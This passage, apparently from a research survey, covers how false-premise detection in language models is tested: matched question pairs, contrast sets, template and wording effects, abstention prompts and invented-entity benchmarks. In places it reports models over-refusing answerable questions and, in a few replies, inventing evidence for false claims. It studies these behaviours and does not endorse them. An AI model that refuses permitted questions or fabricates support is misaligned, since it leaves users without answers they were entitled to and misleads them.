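| Tosses a fair coin (average) | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Adds up word weights | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Objects if the two names rarely occur together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
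| Knows who wrote what | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth rule remains a problem because a language model could use it to solve all four questions without representing who wrote which book. Austen's name and *Emma* appear together in many texts, while Austen and *Frankenstein* seldom do, and the model may have picked up these associations in pretraining. The rule needs some knowledge of the world, so it is more than a surface cue, but it fails when a person is strongly associated with a book they didn't write or weakly associated with one they did. Percy Shelley wrote the preface to *Frankenstein*, so his name often appears near the title, but "When did Percy Shelley publish *Frankenstein*?" has a false premise. "When did Mary Shelley publish *Lodore*?" has a true premise, although few people mention that novel. A model's answers to questions like these can help show which of the last two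 rules it uses.

Crossing is easy to automate. From a list of 100 books by different authors, a program can make 100 true-premise questions, then shift the authors down by one place to make 100 false-premise ones. Every title and author then appears once in each class. Crossing also works for common-sense questions. For example, "How many eyes does a spider have?" and "How many planets does the sun have?" become "How many eyes does the sun have?" and "How many planets does a spider have?"

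The swapped facts have to be false. Napoleon entered Moscow and Tsar Alexander I entered Paris, but Napoleon also entered Paris and Alexander also entered Moscow, so swapping the cities gives two more true premises. Relations with only one right answer, such as the author of a novel, are safer.

Fact-checking research has used this design since 2019. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One reason was that people often wrote the false claims by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. World knowledge seemed to matter less, because a simpler claim-only classifier reached 57.3%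 with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones.

To remove the cues, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and a second passage for each original pair, both stating a contrary fact. For example, they matched "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting passage with a claim and a passage that say he is American. Each claim agrees with one passage and conflicts with the other, so every word in it occurs equally often with both labels.

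They built 956 claim–passage pairs in this way from 239 originals. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the ordinary data to 58.7% on the new pairs, and a BERT model's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Bad labels probably don't explain the fall, since two people who checked 285 of the pairs agreed with 94% of the labels. The systems had apparently relied heavily on the claims' wording.

### One question, two passages

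Schuster and colleagues' sets pair the same claim with two different passages, and the same can be done with questions. For example, "What did the captain call his dog?" can be paired with two versions of a ship's log. The premise is true in the version where the captain brings a dog aboard and false in the version where he refuses to have animals on the ship. Because the question is identical in both cases, its opening, names and topic can't be used to predict the label, and a question-only classifier gets exactly 50%.

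Several contrast sets by Gardner, Basmova and colleagues work like this, though not with false premises. One pairs a passage about a secret agent and a villain with the question "Who is armed with spy gadgets?" Adding a few words to the passage changes the answer from the agent to the villain. The researchers also keep a sentence and replace the image it describes with a similar one that makes the sentence false.

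With this design, a model may learn a shortcut from the passage instead of the question. If the logs that make the premise false usually contain "never" or "refused", a model can use those words to reject the premise without reading the question. A passage-only baseline would reveal this, and crossing two questions with two passages would prevent it. The design also tests whether a model can compare a question with a given passage, which is narrower than testing its general knowledge. A model could do this well and still accept false premises when it has no passage to consult.

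Other datasets keep the passage or image the same and change the question. Du and Hu drew 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0 in which an answerable and an unanswerable question follow the same paragraph. In *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), one model picks out a fact in a picture and writes a caption that includes it. Another writes a true-premise question from the caption, or replaces the fact with a wrong one and writes a false-premise question. The picture alone therefore gives no clue to the label, but the questions may, because a model chooses every wrong fact and writes each question from scratch instead of making a minimal edit.

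### Edits that should not change the verdict

In many generated datasets, the false-premise questions are altered versions of the true-premise ones, though in FalseQA the true-premise questions are the edited ones. A detector could then learn to recognise signs of alteration, such as an odd phrase or a detail that doesn't fit. One way to test for this is to include edits that leave the question answerable.

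*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) builds matched question pairs systematically. It starts with questions that models can answer from supplied passages, then uses language models to edit the question or the passage. The 176 types of edit fall into six categories, including ambiguity, contradiction, missing information and false premises. In one false-premise example, the question refers to a company's "Mars division", but the passage shows that the company doesn't have one. Each category has three levels of severity. A competent model should still answer after a mild edit, but after a medium or severe one it should refuse and give the right reason.

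The mild edits reveal which models refuse whenever something looks unusual. On the benchmark's 1,600 single-passage items, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for it, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%, where a refusal counted only if the reason was right.

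Muhamed and colleagues took two precautions that would also help with matched pairs. They built the single-passage benchmark from 100 questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly before any editing, so a later failure was unlikely to be due to the original question's difficulty. They also kept an edited item only if every model on a panel approved it, because models were poor judges of their own edits. On average, a model passed 91.0% of its own edits, while other models passed only 82.1% of them. In a sample of 180 items, an expert accepted 93.1%.

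Graded edits control the wording less tightly than matched pairs do. The mild and severe versions use different types of edit, and severe ones often involve outright paradoxes, which may stand out in themselves. Models refused more often as severity increased, but this could be because they recognized the problem better or because they were reacting to stranger text. Muhamed and colleagues also acknowledge that planted faults may be less subtle than those in real documents, and that the models on the panel may share blind spots.

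### Same premise, different wording

The converse test keeps the premise and changes the wording. "When did Mary Shelley publish *Emma*?" and "In what year did *Emma*, by Mary Shelley, come out?" rest on the same false premise, so a detector that checks the premise should flag both. If it flags only one, the wording has affected its output.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran a similar test on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They took 25 facts and presented a falsehood about each in five ways. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the prompts differed in what they requested as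 well as in their wording, and only those that asked for the truth invited a correction. Tests that vary only how strongly a question presupposes its premise try to make a cleaner comparison by keeping the request the same.

Consistency alone is also a poor score, because a detector that always objects is perfectly consistent across all wordings of a falsehood, and so is one that never objects. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes the same point about pairs that share a right answer, where how often a model changes its answer cannot distinguish pairs with both answers right from pairs with both wrong.

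Combining the two tests solves this. In another part of their study, Davide and Collovà took 64 more facts, wrote each in the same five ways, and paired every prompt with a true-premise version that differed only in one name, giving 64 × 5 × 2 = 640 prompts. A good detector changes its verdict when the name changes and keeps it when the framing changes. Davide and Collovà argue that this leaves truth as the only signal a classifier can learn. The design does rule out framing as a cue, because both versions share it, but the names could still be a cue unless each one appears equally often in true and false statements.

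### Limits of minimal pairs

A model can fail a pair without using a shortcut. If it does not know who wrote *Lodore*, it can only guess whether "When did Mary Shelley publish *Lodore*?" has a true premise. To make missing knowledge a less likely explanation for failures, researchers can first ask about the fact directly ("Did Mary Shelley write *Lodore*?") and keep only the pairs whose facts the model knows, much as Yuan and colleagues did.

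Passing a matched-pair test is weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues say that their contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong somewhere, but not that it is right everywhere, because nobody can write every relevant variation of a question. For example, a detector may pass the Austen and Shelley set but fail the one with Percy Shelley.

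Test sentences may also be unlike anything users write. Few people would ask how many planets a spider has. *MultiHoax* raises this objection to an earlier dataset that swapped names in existing questions, and adds that a swap can produce a premise that is impossible to verify rather than false. *RPCBench* tries to prevent unnatural wording by requiring both requests in a pair to sound like something a real user would say.

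Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed that artificial test sentences can reveal faults that hardly ever occur in practice. They paired correct translations with slightly damaged ones and checked which version English–German translation systems rated as more probable. To see whether such tests could mislead, they included an error that the systems almost never make, replacing an ordinary noun with *Ding* ("thing"). A small system, trained to imitate a larger one, preferred the correct version in only 94.7% of cases, which would suggest that it sometimes made this error. When they built the pairs from machine translations, which resemble what the system would produce, the figure rose to 98.7%. For another rare error, an overly formal use of the genitive, it rose from 91.2% to 99.6%.

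The trouble arose partly because the systems had to rate two given sentences, whereas they normally write their own. A similar gap arises if researchers test premise detectors by asking for a label but users read their full replies. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend backing up results from minimal pairs with evidence from more natural settings. For false premises, that evidence could come from real questions such as those in CREPE, although these have no matched partners.

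Finally, a pair needs correct labels to be a useful test. When Du and Hu cleaned the FalseQA test set, they found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" under both labels. A detector that gives the same text the same verdict can't get both copies right. Du and Hu reworded the copy with the true-premise label and recorded that the new wording was theirs, not the annotator's.

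## Do models react to sentence templates and question openings?

Matched pairs control for wording, so they can't show how much wording affects a model. To measure that, researchers keep the facts the same and change the wording. If the model then responds differently, it may have learned from its training data to associate a certain sentence frame with a certain response, or it may have been sensitive to the wording before that training. Only experiments that control the training data can show that training is the cause.

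### One template per relation

Shaib and colleagues ran the clearest controlled experiment on learned templates, although their task was recalling facts, not detecting false premises. They fine-tuned (trained further) three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each example linked a subject to an object (Paris to France, for instance) through one of 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre. Each relation had one grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

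Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the sentences vague. A country sentence joined subject and object with "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and a genre sentence used "evidently shares an established relationship with". A model could therefore get a hint of the relation from the template but not from the meaning of the words.

After training, the models had to supply the object in five versions of each template. The table illustrates these versions with the researchers' simpler example sentence. The scores are accuracies for the instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They cover both a relation's own template and one borrowed from another domain, such as the genre template used to ask for a country.

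| Version | Change | Example | Own template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Where is Paris located? | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonym | Key words become synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonym | Key words become opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Disfluent | Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
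| Paraphrase | Same meaning, new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Using a template borrowed from another relation roughly halved accuracy on the exact version, although the subject and the correct object stayed the same. With a relation's own template, models scored almost as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so they barely reacted when the sentence lost its meaning. Larger models handled paraphrases of a relation's own template better, but neither size nor instruction tuning removed the drop in accuracy with borrowed templates.

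The vague wording makes this result less surprising than it looks. Apart from the subject, the template was the only clue to which fact the sentence asked for, so a model had to learn it to do well. In false-premise data with a telltale template, a model can learn either the template or the premise. The experiment shows that models readily learn a template when they have little else to go on, but not which of the two they would rely on when either would work.

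Accuracy fell to 0.24 or less on the disfluent version, even though it keeps the sequence of parts of speech. The models must therefore have relied partly on words, which also complicates the grammatical explanation. Synonyms and antonyms replace only the key words of a sentence, so the remaining words may have been part of the cue.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using FlanV2, a collection of training prompts built from fixed templates. On one of its tasks, classifying the sentiment of a text, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on synonym versions was 0.85 for an example's own templates and 0.48 for others. GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36, respectively. This evidence is weaker because the researchers defined an example's own templates as those with which the model had already answered it correctly. The model would probably do worse on synonym versions of templates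 that had already led it to a wrong answer, even if it had learned no link between template and task. OLMo-2-7B is also the only tested model known to have trained on this data.

### Refusals learned from 36 question templates

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) studied training to refuse, which is closer to premise detection. Vision-language models often answer questions about an image even when it is blank or unrelated to the question. The researchers retrained one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. They tested each version on 500 questions, pairing every question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. As in the tests that pair one question with two passages, a model can't tell from the question's wording when to decline.

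| Training examples | Answers despite a bad image | Declines despite the right image |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Right and blank images, plus random wrong ones | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| Right images, plus refusals from 36 question templates | 77.3% | 0.4% |
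| Instructions with and without false premises | 73.9% | 1.4% |

A language model judged the replies and labeled more of them as unjustified answers than humans did, so the figures in the middle column are probably all too high.

The version trained with 36 question templates is the most informative about wording. Its training set had 3,000 questions with the right images and answers. Another 9,000 examples paired the right image with a question that nobody could answer from a picture, such as when it was taken or what happened next. The correct reply to these was the same refusal sentence that other versions learned for wrong images. This practice in refusing was not enough to make the model decline wrong images too, since it answered between 77.3% and 80.7% of the questions about them across three training runs.

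The refusals it did give depended heavily on the type of question. Three of the ten fields in the test concerned documents or text in images, and their questions resembled the templates. In those three, the model tried to answer only 37 to 42% of questions with bad images, compared with 95 to 100% in the other seven. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to refuse in response to the question text.

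However, the text can't be the whole explanation, because when the same questions appeared with the right images, the model declined only two of all 500. In the document fields, wording similar to the templates seems to have made a refusal more likely, but the image must also have affected whether the model refused. The researchers also acknowledge that a larger or more varied set of refusal questions might have transferred better.

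The last row of the table involves false premises. Ahmed and colleagues trained the model on 12,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, a dataset for teaching models to reject instructions that assume something untrue about an image. Half of the examples called for a rejection. The model still answered 73.9% of questions about bad images, which was fewer than after training on right images alone but more than before any retraining. Learning to reject false premises about good images had not taught it to decline sound questions when the image was bad.

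This failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. The test contained no false premises about good images, so it can't show whether the model had learned to detect those by checking the image or by recognising the wording of the instructions. The LRV-Instruction result also comes from a single training run.

### Stronger presuppositions

Existing models can react to wording even without being trained to detect false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests that presuppose the claim more and more strongly. They counted a reply as correct if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one, so neutral replies counted as wrong.

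The table paraphrases their requests about the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The accuracies cover all of the true or false claims, for GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning and Qwen 3 8B with its "thinking" mode on.

| Level | Request | GPT-OSS, false claims | GPT-OSS, true claims | Qwen, false claims | Qwen, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks whether the claim is true | 72.7% | 46.8% | 80.0% | 57.5% |
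| 1 | Mentions having heard it and asks for more | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.4% | 66.5% |
| 2 | Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 47.9% | 62.6% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| 3 | Mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it | 30.0% | 69.6% | 59.8% | 76.0% |
| 4 | Demands a report confirming it | 15.5% | 75.7% | 55.2% | 81.5% |

Accuracy on false claims fell sharply for both models, but accuracy on true claims rose. For Qwen, the two changes nearly cancelled out, with the average of its accuracies on true and false claims going from 68.8% at level 0 to 68.4% at level 4. Stronger wording made Qwen agree more often with both kinds of claim without making it much worse at telling them apart, which resembles a premise detector with a higher threshold for objecting. For GPT-OSS, the same average fell from 59.8% to 45.6%.

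Larger models were affected too. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 58.8% on false claims and rose from 80.3% to 91.4% on true ones. Reasoning raised most models' accuracy on false claims but did not remove the effect of wording. At level 4, medium reasoning raised GPT-OSS's accuracy from 15.5% to 29.6%. These models are about a year old, so current ones may score differently.

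The five levels differ in more than how strongly they presuppose the claim. Level 0 has no false premise, because it asks whether the claim is true. Levels 3 and 4 ask the model to write something, and a model may go along with the claim to complete the task. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always at these two levels. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) likewise reports that routine task requests make models less likely to correct a false premise. Davide and Collovà also found that the falsehoods they tested persisted mainly when the question asked about something else.

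Levels 1 and 2 make the fairest comparison, since both take the claim for granted and ask for more information about it. From level 1 to level 2, GPT-OSS without reasoning lost 11.5 points on false claims, Qwen with thinking lost only 1.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning gained 2.1. A stronger presupposition may matter a lot for some models and very little for others. The requests still differ slightly, because level 2 asks specifically for evidence in favour of the claim.

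### Trigger words and sentence structure

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) systematically varied the words and grammar that carry presuppositions in German questions about politics. Every prompt presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU.

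The researchers used 23 triggers of seven types, including verbs like "resent", which take a fact for granted, and verbs like "stop", which presuppose an earlier state. They placed each trigger in a plain question, a negated question and a question with a word such as "possibly". They also varied how likely the event was and which parties it involved. This gave 23 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 1,104 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

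GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84.1% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 15.6% and Mistral-7B in 2.4%. Mistral rejected too few for useful comparisons. The table shows how the other two models' rejection rates varied.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger type** | | |
| Interaction particle | 79.9% | 3.1% |
| Change-of-state verb | 89.9% | 18.0% |
| Factive verb | 82.4% | 18.7% |
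| Possessive | 73.6% | 21.5% |
| Quantifier | 85.9% | 12.9% |
| Temporal adjunct | 89.8% | 17.0% |
| Temporal clause | 83.0% | 9.3% |
| **Sentence structure** | | |
| Plain question | 84.5% | 20.5% |
| Negation | 84.9% | 16.3% |
| Modal ("possibly") | 82.8% | 9.4% |

Trigger types had no consistent order of difficulty. Possessives had the lowest rejection rate for GPT-4o but the highest for Llama. When Sieker and colleagues analysed all the conditions together, trigger type had no significant effect of its own on whether either model rejected or accepted the presupposition. On its own, it affected only how often GPT-4o gave an unclear answer, though it also had some effects that depended on other conditions. With only 23 triggers divided among seven types, one or two words could also account for a difference between types.

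Sentence structure had no significant effect on GPT-4o, but Llama rejected fewer than half as many presuppositions in modal questions as in plain ones. Both models rejected presuppositions about unlikely events, such as karaoke, more often than those about likely events, such as speeches. The rates were 94.3% and 73.7% for GPT-4o, and 19.7% and 11.4% for Llama.

These results provide limited evidence about shortcuts. All the presuppositions were false, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the rejection rates. The prompts were also all yes-or-no questions, which leaves out openings such as "why" and "when".

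Changing a trigger's meaning while keeping its position in the sentence would also help. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) does this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It replaces trigger phrases with closely related, loosely related or unrelated ones, and changes the correct label when the presupposition no longer follows. A model that still infers the presupposition from the phrase's position would then get the label wrong.

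### Adding an "Unknown" option

Wording outside the question can also affect a model's answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. All 1,000 conclusions had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. These figures come from the paper's revised version, which tests three models from 2026.

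The word "Unknown" itself made little difference. Replacing it with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving "Unknown" to another place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and replacing the labels with letters usually made little difference.

The same option had little effect on four multiple-choice tests, where models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. The difference may be because a set of statements often leaves a conclusion undecided, so a third verdict makes sense in the true-or-false task. Both datasets in that task include undecidable conclusions, which Ling and colleagues left out of the main test. When they tested some of these separately, the models chose "Unknown" much more often than on the decidable ones, so the models were not choosing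 it indiscriminately.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models abstain on problems they can solve. As evidence, they removed the option and asked again about the conclusions on which the models had abstained. Accuracy was about 66%. But guessing between true and false gives 50%, so this is consistent with much less knowledge than the figure suggests. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

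k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2.

An accuracy of 66% gives k = 0.32. Under this simple model, the extra option kept the models from giving an answer they could have given without guessing in about a third of the cases, and their uncertainty was justified in the rest.

The problems in these tests have no false premises, but the result matters for testing premise detectors. A prompt that offers "false premise" as one of several verdicts may produce more objections than one that only asks the question. Because the option is the same for every question, it can't help a detector tell true premises from false ones, but it can raise both recall and the false alarm rate. Two detectors are therefore hard to compare unless their prompts offer the same options.

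### The missing test of question openings

No published experiment appears to test directly whether training on false-premise questions teaches a model to flag questions because of their openings. Such an experiment would train a detector on data in which one opening is paired with false premises, then test it with the openings swapped, as in the toy example with "Why did" and "When did". The single-cue z-test examines only the data, so it can't show what a model has learned.

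Evidence from existing models is also limited. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives one example, an arithmetic problem that lacked a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it could not determine the total. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model used the invented price and answered $42, so it was clearly not reacting to "Given that" alone. But this is a single problem, and "Given that" can reasonably mean "suppose that", which would make using the price correct.

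A direct test could use four groups of questions, pairing each of two openings with true and false premises. Both openings should presuppose the same thing, as "Why did" and "When did" do. "Did" would be a poor choice for one of them, because "Did Napoleon invade Australia?" has no false premise.

Suppose that the training data pair openings with labels as in the toy example, and that the detector again checks the premise correctly in 60% of cases and follows the opening in the rest. It would then flag these shares of the test questions:

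| | False premise | True premise |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did" | 100% | 40% |
| "When did" | 60% | 0% |

The effect of the premise is the average difference between the columns, ((100 − 40) + (60 − 0))/2 = 60 percentage points. The effect of the opening is the average difference between the rows, ((100 − 60) + (40 − 0))/2 = 40 points. If a detector ignored either the premise or the opening, the effect of the one it ignored would be zero.

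An opening effect of 40 points doesn't prove that the pairing in the training data caused it. The original model may already have objected more often to "why" questions, and any training to object might strengthen that tendency. To check, researchers could train a second detector on the same number of questions, with each opening split evenly between true and false premises. If the second detector's opening effect were 10 points, the pairing would account for the other 30.

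## Do models react to unfamiliar names or to the topic?

Besides templates and openings, a model may react to rare names or to the topic of a question. The evidence is better for names than for openings, because several teams have compared how models treat famous, obscure and invented things.

### How swapped and invented names make rarity a cue

Databases such as Wikidata contain far more obscure people than famous ones. Suppose a program picks 1,000 facts about mostly well-known people, then makes false versions by replacing each person with one drawn at random. Perhaps 90% of the true-premise questions name somebody famous, compared with 20% of the false-premise ones. A detector that flags every question without a famous name would have a recall of 80%, a false alarm rate of 10% and an accuracy of 85%. On a test set where famous names were equally common in both classes, its accuracy would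 be 50%.

Swaps also produce unlikely combinations. Napoleon and Australia are both famous, but few texts discuss them together, so a model could flag the combination even if it hasn't learned where Napoleon fought. Invented names are the extreme case because they never appear in true-premise questions or, if the generator works as intended, in the text the model learned from.

A detector that relies on fame makes two kinds of error, as this table of questions about novels shows.

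| | True premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Famous names | When did Charles Dickens publish *Oliver Twist*? Accepts (right) | When did Charles Dickens publish *Jane Eyre*? Accepts (wrong) |
| Obscure names | When did Susan Ferrier publish *Marriage*? Objects (wrong) | When did Susan Ferrier publish *Belinda*? Objects (right) |

Researchers usually measure fame by Wikipedia page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this practice. It counts how often names occur in a model's training text and finds a strong correlation with Wikipedia popularity for several types of entity.

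Texts seldom mention that something does not exist, so not recognising a name may still be the best evidence a model has that somebody made it up. The strength of this evidence depends on the mix of questions. If 2% of users' questions concern invented things and 10% concern real things that the model doesn't recognise, only 2 in 12 of the unfamiliar names, or about 17%, are invented. A model trained on a set where every unfamiliar name is invented would learn to be far too confident that such names are invented. It should usually reply that it doesn't know the person, not that the person doesn't exist. Most of the studies below count both replies as abstaining.

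### Refusing to discuss unfamiliar people

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 models already represent whether they recognise a name. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found one feature active mainly on known names and another active mainly on unknown ones. The second was active on the invented player "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

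When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly all of their 100 test questions about unknown things and also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in larger models.

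The features came from the model before it was trained to chat or refuse. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the later training used a mechanism that was already there. If so, training a model to object to false premises could work the same way, by attaching objections to an existing signal of unfamiliarity. They did not test this, since their models refused for lack of information and did not dispute a premise.

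Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, compared invented people with obscure real ones, using 42 names of each kind. He asked Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, in Polish who various athletes were. The model refused to answer for 24% of the well-known athletes, 64% of the invented ones and 81% of the obscure real ones. With so few names, the difference between 64% and 81% could be chance, but the refusals clearly did not separate invented athletes from obscure real ones.

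Brzezinka also shifted the model's activations along a direction that separated familiar from unfamiliar athletes. Shifting them one way made the model refuse to discuss any of the well-known athletes, while shifting them the other way made it stop refusing altogether and write fluent biographies of people who don't exist.

### Could the models be reacting to spelling?

Invented names may look invented, so a model could recognise them without tracking which names appeared in its training data. Brzezinka tested this with a larger set of 1,440 names of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Of these, 1,200 were real, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 were invented. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate the real names from the invented ones. The table gives results for the largest model in each of four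 families. The last column gives the rank correlation between the probe's scores and page views among the real names, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Model | AUC, real against invented names | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 0.934 | 0.57 |
| PLLuM-12B (adapted to Polish) | 0.903 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.11 |

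A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters in the names reached an AUC of 0.786, so spelling alone often distinguishes invented names from real ones. The probes scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher, so they used something this classifier had not learned, but that could still have been spelling. The classifier learned only from the names in the dataset, while the language models were trained on vast amounts of text and may be much better at detecting whether a Polish surname looks natural. Brzezinka matched invented and real names on their length in tokens, the chunks of text that models process, but not on their letter patterns or on how common their parts were. He acknowledges that a spelling shortcut remains possible.

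The correlations with page views partly help distinguish familiarity from spelling. Bielik's scores rise steadily from obscure real people to famous ones, which spelling can't easily explain. The probes for Gemma and Qwen separated invented names from real ones but hardly separated famous names from obscure ones. This pattern could come from a probe that relied on spelling or from one that detected whether a name had appeared in the model's training data at all.

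Some studies use better controls. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) removes the simplest spelling cues by using invented names whose letter pairs occur about as often as in the original statements. Ferrando and colleagues avoided invented names by using real things too new for their models to know, 283 songs released after the training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active more often on those titles. People wrote all the titles, so quirks of a name generator can't explain the result, although some titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts.

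### PhantomBench and concepts that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, automated the invention of plausible things on a large scale. A question such as "When was X first introduced?" has a false premise if there is no X. Their pipeline works in three steps:

1. To make technical terms, it splits words from real medical, scientific and legal terms and joins the parts, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half of the words in a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
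2. To make names of events, places and creative works, it joins a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".
3. It searches for each result in Dolma, a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discards any that occurs there.

This produced more than 60,000 concepts. Two people compared a sample with rare real concepts and found them about equally plausible, though the invented names of events and works were less specific. Searching for exact matches can also let through names that nearly match real ones. "Battle for Wagner" closely resembles the battles of Fort Wagner in the American Civil War, and a model that describes those battles has misread the name rather than made something up.

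Jung and Gonen counted how often models gave information about an invented concept instead of abstaining. Six widely used open models did so for 16.2% of questions asking whether the concept existed and 33.4% of questions asking what it meant. Across all question types, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, failed to abstain for only 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but for 35.0% when asked what they meant. For invented events and works, the two rates were nearly the same, at 29.3% and 28.6%. Larger models weren't reliably better at abstaining. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version explained 50.9% of invented terms, while the 8-billion-parameter version explained only 26.4%.

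Jung and Gonen then repeated the questions with real concepts, calling a concept rare if it occurred at most 15 times in Dolma and common if it occurred at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare ones and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones when researchers study made-up answers.

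The same result is a concern for premise detection because questions about rare real concepts usually have true premises. Models that abstain more often on invented things also tend to abstain more often on these questions, so in effect their recall and false alarm rate rise together. However, the correlation compares average rates, so it doesn't show that a model treats any particular invented name like a rare one. Abstaining may also be the honest reply to a question about a rare concept. Measuring how often models wrongly deny that rare concepts exist would require counting actual objections.

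### Swapping in similar people

Random swaps make names rarer partly because the new name need not have any connection to the old one. In *Syn-QA2*, Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) chose replacements more carefully to build the paired questions that Wang and colleagues later used for fact-checking. They started from true Wikidata facts, such as the family relationship between the actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan. They replaced one person with someone who shared at least three of that person's recorded properties, such as occupation, birthplace or education, and put both versions into a question template. The false-premise version in this example is "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?" Their program produced 1,953 candidate pairs from 21 relations, and 1,165 remained after the researchers removed those whose new premise happened to be true.

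They made another 647 pairs from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. For these, they replaced the title of a relevant article with that of the most similar irrelevant one, judging similarity by shared Wikipedia categories.

The table shows how often models of the time correctly judged whether a question had a false premise. A model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

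| Model and prompt | Wikidata questions | HotpotQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4, four examples | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 62% | 46% |
| Llama-2-70B, four examples | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4, with search results (120 pairs of each kind) | 77% | 76% |

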